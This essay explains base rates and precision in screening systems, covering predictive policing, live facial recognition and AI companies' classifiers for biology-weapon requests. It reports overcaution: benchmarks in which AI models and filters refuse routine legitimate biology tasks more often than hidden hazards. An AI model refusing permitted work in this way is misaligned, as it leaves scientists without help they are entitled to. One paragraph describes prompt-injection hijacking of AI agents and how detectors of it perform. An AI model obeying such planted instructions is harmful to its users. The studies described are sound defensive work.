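Place-based prediction software divides a city into small areas and forecasts which of them will have a crime during a given shift. In 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, checked 23,631 forecasts against crime reports. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made the forecasts for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a precision of under 0.5%. For burglary, precision was 0.1%. Police had not patrolled the forecast locations, so patrols could not have lowered these figures by deterring crime.

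The software may still have been useful despite this low hit rate. Most blocks go a long time without a reported burglary, so even a good forecast for a single shift will usually be wrong. A police chief needs to know whether the software picks better places to patrol than an experienced officer would. George Mohler and colleagues tested this in Los Angeles and Kent in a 2015 paper. Their software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did, and patrols that followed it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. However, some of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, so their result deserves less weight than an independent one would.

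A wrong forecast also does much less harm than a wrong detention. Patrol cars have to go somewhere, so sending one to a quiet street only loses whatever good the officers could have done elsewhere. Odds of 1 to 200 may well be enough reason to send a patrol car, but they would never justify detaining someone.

This changes if officers treat the forecast as a reason to stop people once they arrive. The extra stops burden residents in ways the hit rate does not measure, and they can distort later forecasts. Officers record more crime where they spend more time, and software trained on those records sends them back to the same places. Pollanen cites Lum and Isaac, who found that software trained on police records reproduced existing patterns of over-policing, and Ensign and colleagues, who worked out when such feedback makes disparities grow. The feedback could even raise measured precision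 without making the software any better at finding crime.

### Faces on a watchlist

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs on a police watchlist, and alerts nearby officers when two are similar enough. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 250 deployments in London up to 7 September. Together they scanned about 4.07 million faces, produced about 2,400 alerts and led to about 1,270 arrests. Officers confirmed 13 of the alerts as false, so precision was about 99.5%. They recorded about 40 other alerts as true without confirming them, but even if all 40 were wrong, precision would be about 98%.

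Other forces report similar results. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows two confirmed false alerts among roughly 416. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in five months and had nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, though Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. That figure is the false positive rate, which is a poor guide to how far an officer should trust an alert. The police also reported 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 people located for welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate correct alert, about 3% of the alerts were wrong.

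Most facial recognition alerts in London's crowds are correct, despite the low base rate. Perhaps 1 in 1,700 people there is on the watchlist, but the false positive rate is only about 1 in 313,000. Since the system compares each face with around 18,000 watchlist entries, it makes roughly one false match in more than 5 billion comparisons. No behavioural profile has a false positive rate nearly that low. Facial recognition looks for particular faces that police already have photographs of, so it does not have to guess what anyone intends to do.

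Checking an alert is also quick, because an officer can compare the two pictures, talk to the person and look at identification. In the year to September 2025 the system wrongly flagged ten people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. But Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras misidentified in February 2024, told the BBC that the experience was "intimidating" and "aggressive".

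This success depends on conditions that can change. In 2020, 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, compared with 0.56% in 2025. The earlier figure may rest on very few alerts, since 87.5% is seven out of eight. Precision can also fall sharply without the software getting worse. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that, partway through a trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and had one false alert and no correct ones. The false positive rate was almost the same as the Met's, but precision was zero. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that the full trial cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without leading directly to an arrest.

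A longer watchlist would also produce more false alerts. If they rise in proportion to its length, the Met would have had about 700 false alerts instead of 13 with a list of a million people. Precision might stay high if many of the added people walked past the cameras, but police would stop more innocent people.

The published figures do not include missed matches, because officers cannot count wanted people who walk past unnoticed. To measure sensitivity, police would have to put volunteers on the watchlist and send them through the crowd. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether no wanted people passed the railway cameras or some passed and were not recognised.

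An alert can also correctly identify someone who is not wanted for arrest. Some people are on the list because a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers stop them to check that they are complying. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) records 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Precision was above 99% for finding people on the list, but only 46% of alerts led to an arrest.

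Errors may also affect some racial groups more than others. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged that year were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the racial makeup of the crowd. Chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of ten about 5% of the time if half the crowd were Black, but about 0.2% of the time if 30% were.

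The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* cites National Physical Laboratory tests that found the system balanced across ethnic groups at the threshold the force normally uses. Black people could still be wrongly flagged more often. If they are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more chances of resembling someone on it, even when the software is equally accurate for every ethnic group.

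High precision also does not show that the programme is worth its cost. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met cannot prove the programme does more for public safety than other policing would, because the force has not disclosed the true cost of deployments. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects to scanning millions of innocent people at all, an objection that would apply even if the system made no errors.

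### Cheap analysis and the cost of following up

In a 2023 essay for Slate, Schneier argued that the internet had enabled mass surveillance and that AI would enable mass spying. He used "surveillance" to mean collecting data on where people go and whom they contact, and "spying" to mean finding out what they say. Spying used to require a human listener for every conversation, but software can now transcribe, summarise and search millions of them.

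This is compatible with the claim that mass data mining is useless for finding terrorists. In his July 2006 post, Schneier had already said that the NSA's surveillance was useful for monitoring political opposition. People who criticise a government are far more common than terrorists, and many of them do it openly. A government looking for them does not face a tiny base rate, and it may not care much about false alarms. The statistics that make terrorists hard to find therefore offer little protection against political surveillance.

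Cheap analysis weakens part of the 2006 premise about cost. Schneier's imaginary system raised 27 million false alarms a day, enough to occupy more than half a million human reviewers. If a language model could check each alarm for one cent, the checks would cost about $100 million a year, which an intelligence agency could afford. But even if the model correctly dismissed 99.9% of the false alarms, people would still have to investigate some 27,000 a day. The prospects are better if the system judges people instead of events, as in Taipale's staged screening. However, a model that rereads the same phone and bank records may well be misled by the same coincidences as the first screen.

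Confirming an alert is a harder problem than paying to review it. In a 2020 post on apps that warned people they had been near someone with COVID-19, Schneier called the alerts useless without a test that was cheap, fast, accurate and available everywhere. A language model can review an alert cheaply and quickly, but there are too few known plots to show how accurately it recognises one. Police can establish within minutes whether a man in Croydon is the man in the photograph, but they have no comparable check for a crime that nobody has committed yet. In 2012 Schneier asked how a person flagged for such a crime could ever be exonerated.

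The premise also concerned liberty, and automated analysis makes that problem worse. Human reviewers who are short of time leave most private messages unread, but software that clears 27 million false alarms a day may have to read the messages behind every one.

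## Screening requests to AI models for help with biological weapons

AI companies screen their customers for rare threats. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about viruses or toxins is a student, a patient or a scientist, but someone could be trying to make a weapon. The companies want to stop that person without turning the others away.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company screens Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers for the kinds of biology that Anthropic restricts. When a classifier flags a request or answer, a less capable model answers instead. Other systems refuse to answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that companies can also monitor accounts over time, since a person may be gathering information for a weapon through requests that each look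 harmless. Staff may then investigate, ban the account or inform the authorities.

If a weaker model answers a flagged request, a harmless user gets a somewhat worse answer. Human review takes staff time and exposes a private conversation. A ban can cut scientists off from a tool they rely on, and a report to the police can make an innocent person a suspect. Under the cost-benefit rule, each successive response requires a higher probability that the user is a real threat.

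### An example with ten million requests

Suppose 10 of 10 million requests are dangerous. A classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A slower second check then examines every flagged request and keeps 90% of the dangerous ones flagged. The share of false positives among the remaining flags depends on how many harmless requests it also keeps flagged.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Precision | Harmless per dangerous |
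|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,100 |
| After a second check that passes 1% of harmless flags | 8 | 100 | 7.5% | 12 |
| After a second check that passes 20% of harmless flags | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% | 250 |

The classifier's likelihood ratio is 900, far better than that of any behavioural profile used on defendants, yet only about one in 1,100 flagged requests is dangerous. Refusing all flagged requests makes sense if stopping a dangerous one outweighs about 1,100 needless refusals, which it may well do. Banning everyone the classifier flags would be much harder to defend. If a company banned every user still flagged after the better of the two second checks, it would ban 12 harmless people for each dangerous one, assuming each request came from a different person.

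The 20% figure is plausible because most of the classifier's false alarms will be harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a vaccine researcher's questions about a virus, and the second check may wrongly flag these too.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect of hard negatives (harmless cases that resemble the threat) on a related problem. A hijacked agent is an AI program that has started to follow instructions an attacker planted in something it read. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879, caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are actually hijacked, is 7.6% if 2% of sessions are hijacked and 0.4% if 0.1% are. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of the hard negatives. At the 2% attack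 rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

Developers can easily miss this problem in testing. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. Good results also may not carry over to new data. A detector that read the full text of each session had an AUC of 0.999 on one benchmark but 0.520 on another, which is barely better than guessing.

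Judging accounts instead of single requests can help, as counting people instead of events did in the terrorism example. Suppose a weapons project takes 100 requests, and a classifier flags only 5% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent and staff investigate every account with at least three flags in 100 requests, they will investigate 88% of weapons projects and only about 1 in 6,700 harmless accounts. But if the classifier also flags 5% of vaccine researchers' requests, staff will investigate those researchers as often as weapon makers.

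### What the published error rates measure

Repeating this calculation for a real system requires its sensitivity and false positive rate on actual traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists the company's protections against chemical and biological misuse, including real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them and threat investigations, but the list includes neither rate. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Without the starting figure, readers cannot calculate a false positive rate from this reduction. In the ten-million example, 85% fewer false alarms would still leave 1,500 alongside 9 true ones.

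Independent tests show that the classifier intervenes far more often for users in some fields than in others. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in a general index around the time of its launch. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

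The most informative tests include both dangerous and legitimate requests. The BioTIER benchmark has 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the high-risk requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses BioTIER, warns that a high refusal rate does not show how much harm the model does by refusing legitimate requests.

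*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for AI agents that carry out research tasks. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as one might for an antivenom. Another 46 tasks are fictional and conceal a hazard that only technical analysis reveals. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly every system refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. For those systems, the likelihood ratio of a refusal was below 1, so a refusal on this test was evidence that the task was legitimate.

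Systems that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The systems seem to differ mostly in their threshold for refusing, and much less in how well they distinguish the two kinds of task. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had done any work. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

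Wintermute and colleagues tested filters where they are weakest, by filling the routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and keeping it out of the hazardous ones. These figures therefore do not describe ordinary traffic, in which an open request for a weapon is presumably much easier to catch, and a question about a recipe is much less likely to set off a false alarm. The researchers also do not regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe, and treat refusing them as a measure of strictness.

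LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* isolates the classifiers from the rest of the system. LatchBio, a company that helped create the benchmark, ran six openly available classifiers on 73 of its tasks. Four of them show the range:

| Classifier | Hidden hazards flagged | Legitimate tasks flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
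| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | 0.9 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | over 50% | under 0.5 |

Disease names seemed to set off many of the false alarms. Five of the six classifiers flagged a project to control malaria, and four flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard 4 applied its label for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to actual hazards. Most of these classifiers were built for general safety, not biology, and the test left out the other safeguards a company would use. But a screen with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 barely changes the odds that a request is hazardous, whatever the base rate.

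### Why the number of flags does not reveal the base rate

A company might hope to learn how common dangerous requests are by counting flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain why this fails for rare things. They work at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. The rate a detector measures is

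measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

In the ten-million example this comes to

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999 ≈ 0.001001

or about 1,001 flags per million requests, when only one request per million is dangerous. If the number of dangerous requests doubled, the total number of flags would rise from about 10,009 to 10,018. Chance alone typically moves the number of false alarms by about 100 in either direction, so nobody would notice.

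The formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This works only if the company knows its false positive rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.099% instead of 0.1%, it would calculate 121 dangerous requests instead of 10. If it believed the rate was 0.101%, it would get minus 101.

Checking every flag by hand would work better. If reviewers found the 9 dangerous requests among the flags, they could divide 9 by the classifier's sensitivity of 0.9 to estimate that there were 10 in total. But they would have to recognise the dangerous requests and know the classifier's sensitivity to real attackers, who may behave differently from the people who write test questions.

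Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a rare count from real use. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and apparently harmless, even though Anthropic had selected the group for these connections. Some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the work could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Because of how the group was selected, the result gives no base rate for users in general.

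### False alarms and unknowable intentions

A classifier may stop a well-meaning biologist by mistake, for example by treating a question about blood test results as weapons research. It may also stop one after correctly recognising research that could help to make a weapon, without anyone being able to tell what the biologist wants it for. Better training can reduce the mistakes, as Anthropic's August update did, but it cannot reveal intentions that the request does not show.

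Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers very likely harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. The company accepts these false positives deliberately and can reduce them by moving the threshold, at some risk of missing more threats.

The September report describes five cases that show how hard it is to judge intentions. In one, somebody used Claude to draft a grant application for research on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables immune defences. Such knowledge can help a scientist weaken a virus for a vaccine or help someone preserve or enhance what makes it dangerous. The application was about weakening the virus, and the classifier did not block it. In another, a researcher built a collection of venom molecules to develop painkillers and other medicines, but it could also have been used to design paralysing agents. Anthropic says its classifier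 let this work through by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

All the people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Even a researcher's honest account of their work might not show whether it serves a weapons programme. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

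The precision of a biology classifier depends on what counts as a true positive. For the same set of flags, a company may be able to report truthfully that most are correct if it counts any request for restricted virology, or that nearly all are wrong if it counts only requests from people who want to make a weapon.

### The case for blocking anyway

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and expected this to frustrate many legitimate users. It argued that Fable 5 could give someone developing a weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere, and that the result could be catastrophic.

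Blocking requests can be worthwhile even at very low precision. Suppose each needless refusal costs a user $10 worth of time. In the ten-million example, 10,000 such refusals cost $100,000, or about $11,000 for each dangerous request blocked. If a biological attack would do a trillion dollars of damage, blocking is worth that cost if each dangerous request would otherwise raise the probability of an attack by more than about 1 in 90 million.

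But $10 is probably too low for a working biologist. Wintermute and colleagues point out that when an agent works through many steps, one refusal can ruin the whole task. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of refusal, about a third of tasks will fail. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, so users may lose work already done. Refusals that delay a vaccine or a drug could also lead to deaths.

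The benefit may also be smaller than the calculation assumes, because blocking a request achieves little if the same help is available elsewhere. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts, treats it as an open question whether strict filters prevent meaningful help with weapons or mainly impede research. High stakes can justify a screen with low precision, but they cannot make up for a likelihood ratio near 1, because such a screen is little better than blocking the whole subject or a random part of it.

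A second screening stage could improve accuracy by examining the biology of a request instead of its vocabulary. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% when asked to carry out the tasks. The gain is small, and the provider's filters blocked so many tasks that few judgements remained to measure.

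### Verified access

Another approach is to find out who is asking. Anthropic sells the same model in two versions. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to users the company has vetted. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August that a programme developed with the US government had enrolled its first life scientists. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply through an expanded verification programme.

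Verification splits requests into two populations with different base rates. Suppose that biologists who could pass the checks send 100,000 of the 10 million requests and set off 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. If they move to a separate service and all 10 dangerous requests remain outside it, the public classifier raises 2,000 false alarms along with its 9 true ones. Precision rises from 0.09% to 0.45%, with no change to the classifier. The base rate among the remaining 9.9 million requests is almost the same as before, so nearly all the improvement comes from removing harmless requests that the classifier tends to mistake for dangerous ones.

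If the vetting keeps all 10 dangerous requests out of the verified group, that group has a base rate of zero, and the company can safely relax its screen there. If one of the 10 comes from a verified user, the group's base rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times the rate in the original population, and that user has access to a more helpful model. A person with harmful intentions and the right skills might work in biological research, so verified users still need some monitoring.

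Vetting also produces errors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that identity checks raise privacy concerns, can fail against stolen identities and may exclude legitimate users. A student or independent scientist who cannot get verified stays in the public group, where virology questions look more suspicious once most virologists have left.

Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. That seems right for dual-use research, since an institution's identity and record can provide evidence that the request alone cannot. It is less clear that companies can judge institutions well, especially abroad.

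### When to tell the authorities

A classifier's flag is almost never enough reason to contact the police. Even after the better second check in the ten-million example, investigators would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12 for a report to have an even chance of being right. If the second check did poorly on hard negatives, they would need a ratio of about 250.

A case from May 2026 shows where such evidence can come from. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how easily it spread and escaped immune defences. Similar work could contribute to vaccines. The block kept Claude from helping, but the company investigated further because the application described civilian researchers working at a military institute.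 The investigation connected the request to a service used by dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Many of them were virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

Anthropic banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with other affected AI companies and with government authorities, but it does not say whether those authorities included the police. The bans did not end the activity, because the operator regained access within days.

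The institutional connection was useful because it was a different kind of evidence from the wording of the request, but it did not prove that anyone wanted to build a weapon. Such evidence may justify telling a government agency that can compare the findings with what it already knows, but not accusing a particular scientist of a crime. A report to the police needs evidence about a person's intentions, such as an explicit plan to hurt people. If an attack seems imminent, a company should report it even if the odds are fairly low, because many people could die while it waits for better evidence. That report should state how uncertain the company is, so that the police do not mistake a classifier's flag for a finding of guilt.
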